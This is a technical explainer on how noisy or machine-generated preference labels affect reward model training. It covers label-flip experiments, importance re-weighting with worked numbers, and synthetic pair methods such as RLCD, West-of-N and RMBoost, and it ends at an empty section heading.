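Researchers usually measure the damage by corrupting a known share of labels they trust. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels with random draws from the seven-point scale, which runs from −3 to +3 with a tie at 0. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven, so far fewer preferences are reversed than labels are replaced.

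| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (calculated) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

At 100% noise, as many labels agree with the original preference by chance as contradict it, and the rest are ties. The labels then contain no information, and the scores are close to 0.5, the same as guessing. At 50% noise, RewardBench accuracy fell by almost nine points. Accuracy fell much more on reasoning (from 0.804 to 0.619) than on safety (from 0.897 to 0.878).

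The researchers also tried what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one point up or down the scale with equal probability. RewardBench averages ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, even when every label had moved. But a one-point move can turn a slight preference into a tie and can't reverse a preference, and the upward and downward moves cancel on average. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models tolerate systematic bias like that of the length-biased judge, which always errs in the same direction.

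Under shift noise, averages moved by four points without a trend, so the fall from 0.843 to 0.804 at 25% random replacement may be partly chance, especially since RM-Bench showed no fall. These models were trained with a loss that fits the boundaries between the seven levels, not the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and this may make them more tolerant of shifted labels.

Theory predicts this slow decline followed by a collapse. Symmetric noise multiplies the distance of p from ½ by 1 − 2ε, while the random error in an average of N labels falls with the square root of N. A developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the majority preference as reliably as without noise. This multiplier is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

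*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same dependence on ε for a simplified language model. In the analysis, the model's internal features form two clusters, one for each correct preference. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until ε comes close to ½. The required gap between ε and ½ shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the dataset size, so more noise is tolerable with a larger dataset. The result covers only the ranking of each pair, so the reward gaps may still be too small.

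The researchers tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about two kinds of AI behaviour, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate for the behaviour whose positive and negative statements had more distinct features. This supports the theory, although they trained policies with DPO and two similar methods, not separate reward models.

Im and Li also suggest that their theorem would still apply if each example had its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. This is reasonable only when the flip rates are unrelated to the features the model uses. In the second dataset above, the average flip rate is 20%, but the errors follow a feature of the pairs, so no amount of data will correct them.

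Labels can also be uninformative without favouring the wrong response. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated 16,384 training comparisons with a known reward. For 10% to 80% of the pairs, they replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of these ambiguous pairs grew, choosing the option that the network scored higher lost more true reward, and the loss varied more between runs.

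In their theory, clear preferences help because small errors in the reward then seldom change which response wins. The theory bounds regret by a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α is near 1 if close calls are rare and near 0 if they may be common. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,000 when α is near 1, but only about 10 when α is near 0.

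### From the reward model to the policy

Reinforcement learning can greatly enlarge a small bias in the reward. With the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ),

where π₀ is the starting model. A bonus of 1.0 for long responses therefore multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(1/τ). That factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

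In the earlier pair, the human reward favours the short response by 0.5 and the judge's reward favours the long one by 0.5. If these are the only two possible responses and the starting model gives them equal probability, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 produces the long response 0.7% of the time under the human reward and 99.3% of the time under the judge's. Shrinkage acts more like a larger τ, so how much it matters depends on how developers use the reward.

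Random errors in the scores also do more harm after selection, because the response with the highest score tends to have a favourable error. Suppose the true rewards of candidate responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. The response chosen by best-of-16 selection then scores 2.50 above the mean on average, but its true reward is only 1.25 above the mean. With a perfect reward model, its true reward would be 1.77 above the mean.

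Large errors are especially dangerous under such selection. Afsharrad and colleagues found that a reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and no added noise misranked 433 RewardBench pairs. On those pairs it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, which implies a 98% probability that the worse response is better, and some errors reached 20 points. Their own model misranked 282 pairs, by 0.5 points on average, but it learns a different reward scale, so the error sizes are not directly comparable.

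In the simple best-of-16 example, more candidates would still help on average. With real reward models, the score can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call over-optimization. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given number of labels can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the small models to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and scored the chosen responses with the large one.

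In one version of the experiment, the labels always favoured the response that the large model scored higher. In the other, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. In both versions, the highest true reward that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The fit was slightly worse with the random labels (R² of about 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.99), but R² doesn't measure how much the noise lowered the reward.

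The random labels follow the Bradley-Terry model of the reward that the researchers wanted to recover, so the 33.6% is a disagreement rate, not a flip rate. With enough data, a reward model can recover the correct reward gaps from these labels, without the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can learn from variable labels, but it doesn't test labels from a mistaken judge.

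Gao and colleagues measured how label errors affect the trained policy. They also used a large reward model as the ground truth, corrupted its labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained small language models on them with DPO. They measured win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting model. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained models still won more than half of the comparisons, but at 50% they did worse than their starting models.

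The pattern was similar for three types of noise: random flips, labels drawn from a flattened preference distribution, and labels based on rewards with added Gaussian error. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. But none of these types favours a particular feature of the responses, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a judge that consistently rates longer answers higher.

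## How does importance re-weighting recover the human-labelled risk?

Machine labelling produces some labels more often, and others less often, than people would. Importance re-weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that restores the human proportions. It relies on a change of measure, which rewrites an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. The same method can rewrite the average loss over machine labels as a weighted average over human labels, which shows what a reward model learns when nobody corrects the labels.

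### What uncorrected training minimises

Let z stand for a complete example (a prompt, two responses and a label) and L(z) for its loss. Shen and colleagues start from R′, the risk under machine labels:

R′ = Σ Pr′(z) L(z)

= Σ Pr∗(z) × [Pr′(z)/Pr∗(z)] × L(z)

= Σ Pr∗(z) β(z) L(z).

The first line is the definition of expected loss. The second multiplies and divides each term by the clean probability Pr∗(z), and the third replaces the ratio with β. Training on machine labels therefore has the same objective as training on human labels with each example weighted by β.

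For a fixed pair, β is the machine's probability of the label divided by the human one. Let p(l) be the probability that people give label l. Under symmetric noise, the machine gives l either by reporting a human l correctly or by flipping the opposite label, so

β(l) = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − p(l))/p(l).

In the earlier example pair, 80% of people prefer response A and the machine flips 20% of labels. The machine labels A as better 68% of the time, so β is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85 for an A label and 0.32/0.20 = 1.6 for a B label. Compared with human data, uncorrected training gives A labels 15% too little weight and B labels 60% too much.

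With the Bradley-Terry loss, the resulting error has a simple form. If the reward model scores A above B by a gap g, its loss on a B label exceeds its loss on an A label by exactly g. The noise moves a share p − p̃ of the labels from A to B, where p and p̃ are the human and machine probabilities of A, so

R′ = R + (p − p̃)g,

where R is the human-labelled risk. In the example, every point of reward gap adds 0.12 to the risk, which pushes the model towards smaller gaps. The correct gap of 1.39 has a human-labelled risk of 0.50, and the shrunken gap of 0.75 has one of 0.54. On machine labels the order reverses: the correct gap has a risk of 0.67 and the shrunken one 0.63.

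### Weighting machine labels back to human ones

To recover R from machine-labelled data, start from the human-labelled risk and multiply and divide by the noisy probability instead:

R = Σ Pr∗(z) L(z)

= Σ Pr′(z) × [Pr∗(z)/Pr′(z)] × L(z)

= Σ Pr′(z) w(z) L(z).

The last line is an average over machine-labelled examples, which developers have in large numbers. Liu and Tao took this identity from domain adaptation, where the training and test data come from different sources, and applied it to noisy labels.

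In the example, w is 0.80/0.68 = 1.18 for an A label and 0.20/0.32 = 0.63 for a B label. These weights average to 1 over the machine's labels, because A contributes 0.68 × 1.18 = 0.80 and B contributes 0.32 × 0.63 = 0.20. The weighted risk of the correct gap is 0.50 again.

The identity holds for every reward model, so the model with the lowest weighted risk also has the lowest human-labelled risk. Exact weights therefore correct the rankings that symmetric noise distorts. In the earlier example with four responses, noise placed D above A although A was better. With the weights, the fitted rewards correctly put A 4 points above C and D 3.8 points above C.

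### Why β explodes and w does not

Shen and colleagues warn that their re-weighting factor "will explode to a very large number" when the machine's label is wrong. The warning concerns β. If nearly everyone prefers A, the human probability of a B label is close to zero, and β divides by it. The correction weight has that small number on top. With ε = 0.2, the values are:

| People who prefer A | Label | Human probability | Machine probability | β | w |
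|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 80% | B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| 99% | A | 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 99% | B | 0.01 | 0.206 | 20.6 | 0.05 |

When 99% of people prefer A, a B label is almost certainly a mistake, and the correction nearly removes it from the training data. As agreement among people approaches 100%, w for the B label approaches 0 and w for the A label approaches 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.25 here. Under symmetric noise, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − ε), so every weight stays below 2 if the flip rate is below one half.

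Even a very large β causes only a limited error in the risk, because it multiplies the frequency of a rare label. In the last row, B labels have 20.6 times their proper weight but make up only 1% of human labels, so their total share is 0.206. As p approaches 1, that share falls towards ε, and it stays below one half whenever most people prefer A. A large β therefore means that one label is far too common relative to its human frequency, while the error in the risk is R′ − R = (p − p̃)g.

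Using β in place of w would be much worse than making no correction. In the 99% case, B labels would have a total weight of 0.206 × 20.6 = 4.24, against 0.64 for A labels. The reward model would learn to score B 1.9 points above A, although only one person in a hundred prefers B.

### Computing the weight from a flip rate

The definition of w contains the human probability of the label, which is what machine labelling was supposed to save developers from measuring. Liu and Tao replace it with the noise model. Suppose the machine flips positive labels at rate ρ₊ and negative labels at rate ρ₋. It then gives a positive label with probability

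p̃ = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p + ρ₋.

Solving for p and dividing by p̃ gives the weight for a positive label:

w = (p̃ − ρ₋) / ((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p̃).

For a negative label, the two rates swap places in the numerator and p̃ becomes the machine's probability of a negative label. With symmetric noise, both cases reduce to

w = (p̃ − ε) / ((1 − 2ε)p̃),

where p̃ is the machine's probability of the label it gave. For the A label in the running example this is 0.48/(0.6 × 0.68) = 1.18, and for the B label it is 0.12/(0.6 × 0.32) = 0.63. The formula needs only p̃ and ε, though developers have to estimate both.

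At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels are then random and no weighting can extract information from them. The numerator can become negative when p̃ is estimated. The true p̃ can't fall below ε, since flips alone make every label at least that common, but an estimate can. If a developer estimates p̃ for the B label at 0.15 instead of 0.32, the formula gives a weight of −0.56, and training would push the model to do worse on that example. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this. Liu and Tao also point out that if the original training objective is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima, non-negative weights keep it convex. Some corrections that change the loss itself don't preserve convexity.

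A developer who knew p̃ and ε exactly could calculate p and train on it as a soft label, without weights. The expected loss would be the same, and the loss would vary less because it wouldn't depend on which label the machine happened to give. Weights have an advantage when the estimate of p̃ is poor, because the actual labels still influence the result. Suppose the developer estimates p̃ at 0.60 when it is really 0.68. A soft label calculated from that estimate leads to a gap of 0.69, while weights calculated from it lead to a gap of 1.04, which is closer to the correct 1.39.

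The identity R = Σ Pr′(z) w(z) L(z) holds however the errors arise, but the formula with ε assumes symmetric noise. The length-biased judge described earlier chose the long response 62% of the time, while people chose it 38% of the time. The true weights for that pair are 0.38/0.62 = 0.61 for the long response and 0.62/0.38 = 1.63 for the short one, and they would remove the bias completely. With ε = 0.2, the formula would instead give 1.13 for the long response and 0.78 for the short one, because it treats the judge's preference for length as a human preference weakened by noise and strengthens it. The reward model would then score the long response 0.87 higher than the short one, compared with 0.5 higher without any correction, whereas human labels would lead it to score the short response 0.5 higher.

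### How random order makes the noise symmetric

Randomly ordering the two responses replaces a position-biased judge's two flip rates with a single rate. For example, a judge might err on 5% of pairs when the first response is better and on 35% when the second is better. Suppose this judge is shown the pair on which 80% of people prefer A.

If A comes first, the judge chooses A with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.83. If A comes second, it chooses A with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.53. With each order equally likely, the average is 0.68. Symmetric noise gives the same probability when ε = 0.2, the mean of the 5% and 35% error rates.

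The same averaging explains why Nishimori and colleagues can shuffle data that already carry labels. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first response was originally better. After the shuffle, among pairs whose first response is better, a share π kept their order and have flip rate ρ₊, while the remaining 1 − π were swapped and have flip rate ρ₋. The average flip rate across both groups is πρ₊ + (1 − π)ρ₋, and the same calculation gives the same rate for pairs whose second response is better.

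However, shuffling after labelling equalises only the average rates. Every pair also ends up with the same flip rate if the original order was unrelated to the responses. But if one model's answers always came first, the errors still depend on which model wrote the answer after the shuffle, and a single ε in the weight formula is wrong for individual pairs. Randomising the order before the judge sees the pair is safer. Even then, the correction assumes that the flip rate does not vary with the content of the responses. Nishimori and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation, and give the example that annotators mislabel similar responses more often than clearly different ones.

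### What the consistency theorem guarantees

With a finite dataset, the weighted average only approximates the human-labelled risk. Liu and Tao bound the error for all models in a class at once. In the symmetric case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the weighted average over n examples and the human-labelled risk is at most

w_max × C + b√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here w_max is the largest weight, b is an upper limit on the weighted loss, and C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random labels. For many classes, C shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both terms then go to zero as the data grow, and the human-labelled risk of the model that minimises the weighted average approaches the lowest its class can achieve, a property called consistency. By the theorem built on the bound, any loss function designed for clean labels can be used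 with the weights, and learning is then as fast as on clean data, up to a constant.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The flip rate depends only on the clean label, never on the prompt or the responses.
- The two flip rates add up to less than 1, which for symmetric noise means ε < 0.5.
- The weighted loss has an upper limit.
- The developer knows p̃ and the flip rates, or estimates them accurately.

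The Bradley-Terry loss is bounded only if the rewards are. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Nishimori and colleagues restricted the reward model's output to between −20 and 20. The loss then can't exceed about 40, and with ε = 0.2 the weighted loss can't exceed about 50. Even with 100,000 labels and 95% confidence, the second term of the bound alone is 0.19, which is large compared with a risk of 0.50. The theorem is better evidence of what training would produce with unlimited data than of how accurate a particular reward model is.

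Estimating p̃ slows convergence. For one estimation method, the error Liu and Tao derive may shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it could take 16 times as many labels, compared with 4 times at the usual square-root rate. They must also assume that the estimator can represent the true probabilities. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) say they know of no unbiased way to estimate importance weights. A weighted average with estimated weights is therefore biased in finite samples, although it can still converge to the right value.

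### Labels the machine never gives

A weight can only make an existing label count more or less. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the judge chooses A every time. The weight on its A labels is 0.8/1 = 0.8, and the dataset contains no B labels to weight. The human-labelled risk is 0.8 × L(A) + 0.2 × L(B), but the weighted risk is only 0.8 × L(A).

With no B labels for this pair, the weighted risk keeps falling as the gap grows. When the gap increases from 1.39 to 5, the weighted risk drops from 0.18 to 0.005, while the human-labelled risk doubles from 0.50 to 1.01. A weight of 0.8 instead of 1 only slows the growth of the gap.

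The identity for w therefore holds only if every label that people might give has a positive probability under the machine, which is called the support condition. A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. Fang and colleagues prove, for general shifts between training and test data, that the weighted risk equals the true risk if the training support covers the test support. They also prove that otherwise the weighted risk is below the true risk for every model, provided the loss is always positive, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.

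The opposite case, in which the machine gives labels that people never would, is harmless. If everyone prefers A but the judge sometimes chooses B, the weight on B is 0 and the wrong labels drop out. The identity for β fails here because it would divide by zero, so the two directions need opposite support conditions.

Symmetric noise with ε above zero always satisfies the condition for w, because flips give both labels a probability of at least ε. Real judges may not satisfy it. Norman and colleagues found a judge that gave almost the same verdict each time it was shown a pair in the same order. Such a judge gives one label a probability near 0 or 1 for most pairs, regardless of what people prefer. Developers can also cause the problem by rounding. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.68 satisfies the condition, but if developers record only the more probable label, they get A every time.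 Keeping the probability as a soft label, or drawing the label at random from it, preserves some weight on B.

The average weight can reveal missing support. When the condition holds, correct weights average 1 over the machine's labels, but they average only 0.8 in the example of the judge that always chooses A. Many applications divide the weights by their average so that they add up to the number of examples, which turns 0.8 into 1 and hides the shortfall. Checking the average also requires knowing the human probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that existing statistical tests are poor at detecting a difference in support when the two distributions already differ in other ways.

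### Pooling similar pairs

A judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair fails the support condition on that pair but may satisfy it across a group. Suppose 100 pairs each contain an answer from model A and one from model B, and 80% of people prefer A's answer on every pair. The judge chooses A on 68 of the pairs and B on the other 32. Its overall rate of choosing A is therefore 68%, so the weights are again 1.18 and 0.63, and the weighted totals are 80 and 20. A reward model that treats the pairs alike learns the correct reward gap of 1.39.

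Pooling assumes that people's preferences are about the same on all the pairs in the group, and that the judge's verdict is unrelated to any feature of a pair that the reward model can detect. The second assumption fails if the judge chose B exactly where B's answer was longer. Every label on those 32 pairs favours B, and a positive weight can't reverse a label, so the reward model can wrongly learn to prefer B there even though the weights make the group's totals correct.

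Splitting the group by length exposes the error but brings back the problem of missing labels. Among the 32 pairs where B is longer, the judge never chooses A, although 80% of people do. Large groups can therefore hide a systematic bias that small groups may lack the labels to correct. The same trade-off affects any estimate of p̃ that smooths over similar pairs.

Human labels can supply the part of the risk that machine labels miss. Fang and colleagues divide a small clean dataset into examples that the noisy training data could have contained and examples that it couldn't have. They use the first part to find weights for the training data and include the second part directly in training. For the judge that always chooses A, the weighted machine labels would supply 0.8 × L(A), and human labels in favour of B would supply the remaining 0.2 × L(B).

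One example of the method is separating red from blue points on a grid of four squares. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, but there is one clean example in each of the four. In one colour arrangement, ordinary weighting works well, so the rule the classifier learned on the left must also fit the squares on the right. In the other arrangement, ordinary weighting fails completely, while the extended method still works. Similarly, what a reward model learns from other pairs can make up for missing labels, but only if those labels follow the same pattern.

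Xia and colleagues use human labels to measure the error of the machine-labelled loss, then subtract that error. Their method avoids the support condition for labels because it never divides by the machine's label probability.

### Variance, effective sample size and clipping

Even when the support condition holds, a very small machine probability makes the weighted risk unreliable. Suppose people choose B 20% of the time and the judge does so 1% of the time. Each B label then needs a weight of 20, and each A label a weight of 0.81. A sample of 100 labels contains one B label on average, and that label carries a fifth of the total weight. If a sample contains two B labels, the total weight on B doubles. In 37% of samples, there are no B labels at all.

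Statisticians summarise the loss of precision with the effective sample size. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines it, this is the number of examples multiplied by the squared mean of the weights and divided by the mean of their squares:

N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, N, when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. One of the textbook's examples estimates the mean of a normal distribution beyond five standard deviations. With a poor choice of sampling distribution, only about 3 of 10 million samples have a weight above zero. For the judge that chooses B 1% of the time, 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 22.

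Clipping limits the weights to a chosen range. It reduces the variance but moves the result away from the human-labelled risk. One of Xia and colleagues' algorithms takes a clipping range as an input, although its weights correct for a change in the responses, not in the labels. For the 1% judge, a limit of 5 has the following effect:

| Weight on B labels | Reward gap learned with unlimited data | Effective sample size per 100 labels |
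|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weights) | 4.60 | 100 |
| 5 (clipped) | 2.77 | 81 |
| 20 (full weight) | 1.39 | 22 |

Clipping the weights at 5 keeps most of the precision, but the learned gap is twice as large as it should be. With few labels, the clipped estimate may still be better, because the full weights vary so much. As the dataset grows, the random error shrinks but the bias from clipping remains, so the limit should rise too. Under symmetric noise, the weights need no upper limit because they never exceed 1/(1 − ε).

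The effective sample size can be misleading. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, find that the formula's derivation relies on several approximations that are often unrealistic. The formula is meant to estimate how many clean examples would give an equally precise result. That number depends on what one is averaging, but the formula uses only the weights.

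The effective sample size can therefore give false confidence. In the 37% of samples with no B labels, every weight is 0.81, so the formula gives 100 out of 100. These samples appear to be the best, even though they contain no information about B.

The formula can also understate the precision of the re-weighted estimate, since it never exceeds N. In the running example with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, it gives 94 per 100 labels. But when the reward gap is 1.39 and the weights are exact and divided by their average, the estimated risk is as precise as one from about 136 human labels. The machine gives the rarer, high-loss B label more often than people do, so the sample contains more information about the part of the loss that varies most.

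That apparent gain depends on already knowing the weights. Since p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), any error in p̃ becomes 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large in p. An error of one percentage point in p̃ becomes 1.7 points in p at a flip rate of 20%, and 10 points at 45%. At a 45% flip rate, as calculated earlier, developers need about 100 times as many labels to detect what most people prefer, yet the effective sample size is still 55 per 100 labels if everyone prefers A.

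## How does the way response pairs are produced change the re-weighting factor?

So far β has measured only label error, because the human and machine labels covered pairs from the same source. Developers can also ask a language model for a good response and a bad one, and record the good one as preferred without comparing the two. The model would not normally write those responses, so the pairs differ from the ones people label, and β has to account for this difference too.

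### Three ways to make a labelled pair

In RLAIF, the judge chooses between two sampled responses, which are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to ruin someone's reputation. Both sampled responses helped the user do it, yet the judge, LLaMA 7B, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better.

An alternative, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), uses two versions of the prompt, for example one that asks for a harmless response and one that asks for a harmful response. RLCD automatically labels the response to the "harmless" version as "better".

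In RMBoost, the method of Shen and colleagues, the model first writes one response in the ordinary way. The developer then chooses whether the second response should be better or worse, and the model writes it with the first response in its prompt. The instruction lists qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the model picks a few to improve or worsen. Shen and colleagues argue that models often make mistakes when they compare responses on several qualities at once, but are good at changing a response in a specified way.

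### Deriving β for generated pairs

For any method, β is the product of a response factor and a label factor:

β = [Pr′(y₁, y₂|x) / (Pr(y₁|x) Pr(y₂|x))] × [Pr′(l|x, y₁, y₂) / Pr∗(l|x, y₁, y₂)].

The response factor, on the left, is above 1 for pairs that the method produces too often. The label factor, on the right, compares the label probabilities for a given pair. RLAIF's response factor is 1, so all its error is in the label factor.

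The response factor multiplies the loss on both possible labels equally, so it doesn't change the best reward gap for a pair. If the method can produce every pair, a perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data would learn the same rewards with or without this factor. An error in the label factor does change the gap, so it can make sense to accept a shift in the responses to get more accurate labels. But real reward models have limited data and must compromise between pairs, so the shift can make their rewards less accurate.

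For RLCD, write I₊ and I₋ for the instructions that ask for a good and a bad response. When the label favours y₁, the noisy distribution is

Pr′(x, y₁, y₂, l) = Pr(x) Pr(l) Pr(y₁|x, I₊) Pr(y₂|x, I₋).

Dividing by the clean distribution cancels Pr(x) and leaves

β = Pr(l) Pr(y₁|x, I₊) Pr(y₂|x, I₋) / [Pr(y₁|x) Pr(y₂|x) Pr∗(l|x, y₁, y₂)].

In RMBoost, the model writes y₁ from the ordinary prompt, so that term cancels as well. With I for the editing instruction,

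β = Pr(l) Pr(y₂|x, y₁, l, I) / [Pr(y₂|x) Pr∗(l|x, y₁, y₂)].

RMBoost shifts the distribution of one response in each pair and RLCD shifts both, so we might expect a smaller response shift from RMBoost. The shift may not be smaller, however, because a heavily edited response can be very unlike anything the model would write unprompted.

### What a reward model learns from contrasting prompts

Suppose every response is either good or bad, the ordinary prompt produces both equally often, and 80% of people prefer a good response to a bad one. Suppose also that the positive prompt produces a good response 80% of the time and the negative prompt 20% of the time. RLCD then labels a good response as better than a bad one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It gives the wrong label when the positive prompt produces a bad response and the negative prompt produces a good one, which has probability 0.2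 × 0.2 = 0.04.

RLCD avoids a judge's errors, but its labels are too confident. Among pairs with one good and one bad response, 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the labels favour the good one, whereas 80% of people do. The reward model therefore learns a reward gap of 2.77 between the two responses, when the correct gap is 1.39. The re-weighting factor β is 1.6 for the label that favours the good response and 0.4 for the label that favours the bad one.

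More generally, the log-odds of an RLCD label are the difference between two scores, one for each response, where the score is

r(x, y) = ln[Pr(y|x, I₊) / Pr(y|x, I₋)].

This is a Bradley-Terry model, so with enough data the reward model learns exactly this score. A response gets a high reward if it looks like it came from the positive prompt. If that prompt also tends to produce longer responses, length becomes part of the reward, and the labels are systematically biased in the same way as a length-biased judge's. For this reason, Yang and colleagues advise making the two prompts as similar as possible. Their assistant still wrote much longer answers to requests for help, averaging 118 tokens against 79 for the untrained model and 35 for one trained with RLAIF. They suggest that longer answers are often more helpful, which may be true, but the labels can't separate helpfulness from length.

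### How good is the exchange?

In a simplified calculation, Yang and colleagues give response quality scores a standard deviation of 1 and assume that an RLAIF judge estimates each score with an error that has the same standard deviation. The judge labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 53% of hard pairs, whose scores differ by at most 0.2. If contrasting prompts shift the average qualities 3 points apart, the label is correct for 57% of hard pairs and, by the same assumptions, about 98% of all pairs. Hard pairs also fall from about 11% of the data to about 1%.

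Real labels were much less accurate. Yang and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model trained on human preferences:

| Model that made the data | Method | Correct labels, harmlessness | Correct labels, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | RLAIF | 44% | 56% |
| LLaMA 7B | RLCD | 54% | 68% |
| LLaMA 30B | RLAIF | 46% | 66% |
| LLaMA 30B | RLCD | 60% | 74% |

RLCD, which chooses each label in advance, did better in every comparison, but even its best harmlessness labels were wrong 40% of the time by this measure.

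The advantage also depends on how weak the judge is. Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD responses but had a judge relabel them. With LLaMA 7B, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA 30B, this fell to 55%, and GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the judge's labels in 64% of story outline comparisons. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, so a developer today probably gains less from avoiding them.

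In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used an existing preference model to pick the best and worst as the labelled pair. They prove that if the model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.1, then with enough samples people prefer the selected winner with a probability of at least 0.8. The proof assumes that some possible pair would get a unanimous human preference.

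The response shift is extreme. The response factor is N(N − 1)/2 × (u − v)^(N−2), where u and v are the percentile ranks of the better and worse response, written as fractions. With N = 64, it is about 580 for responses at the 99th and 1st percentiles and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for responses at the 75th and 25th. Ordinary pairs almost never appear in the data, and no realistic weight could make up for their absence.

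West-of-N still improved reward model accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on half of the human data agreed with 70.9% of held-out human labels. Adding West-of-N pairs raised this to 72.5%, while adding machine-labelled pairs made from only two samples lowered it to 70.2%. Pace and colleagues attribute the gain to cleaner labels and to using responses from the same model that reinforcement learning would train. The responses in the human data came from other sources and were far less probable under that model.

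### RMBoost's experiments

Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost in 2024 with models that are now old. PaLM 2-L generated most of the data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated some for comparison. The researchers trained four small reward models: Gemini-Nano-1, Gemini-Nano-2, PaLM 2-XXS and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2B. The QA Feedback dataset contains long answers based on Wikipedia passages (about 15,000 training pairs), UltraFeedback covers general requests (34,000), and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts (93,000). Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with the dataset's own label.

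These are the results for Gemini-Nano-1:

| Training data | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 63.67% | 79.69% | 74.61% |
| Real + RLAIF | 61.33% | 76.17% | 73.83% |
| Real + West-of-N | 60.94% | 88.28% | 75.00% |
| Real + RLCD | 64.06% | 88.67% | 76.56% |
| Real + RMBoost | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |

Adding RLAIF pairs made the reward model worse on all three datasets, so extra data alone doesn't explain RMBoost's gains. RMBoost's detailed instructions seem to matter, because when Shen and colleagues replaced the list of qualities with a plain request for a good or bad response, accuracy on QA Feedback fell to 63.67%, the same as with real data alone.

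Some of the differences are probably too small to mean anything. Most of the published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the researchers scored 256 test pairs, although the full test sets are larger. If so, RLCD's gain over real data on QA Feedback is one pair and RMBoost's is 11, while the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 percentage points. The pattern across experiments is stronger evidence. When mixed with real data, RMBoost beat RLCD in 11 of 12 combinations of reward model and dataset and tied in the other, though these results aren't independent because the reward models shared generated data. In a test with the larger Mistral 7B, RMBoost data improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point on each of two datasets.

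RLCD slightly outperformed RMBoost on all three datasets when Gemini-Nano-2 was trained on synthetic data alone: 61.33% to 60.55% on QA Feedback, 79.69% to 79.30% on UltraFeedback and 73.83% to 73.44% on TL;DR. Each gap would be only one or two test pairs. Synthetic data alone generally did worse than real data alone, and a pilot mixture with seven synthetic pairs for each real one made the results worse.

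GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback scores, as Pace and colleagues note, although Shen and colleagues describe them as human ratings. A reward model's score of 90% in the UltraFeedback column therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. The test also includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5, which makes it easier. The evidence about human preferences comes from QA Feedback and TL;DR, where RMBoost's gains over real data for Gemini-Nano-1 were 4.3 and 2.7 points.

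### Does β explain the results?

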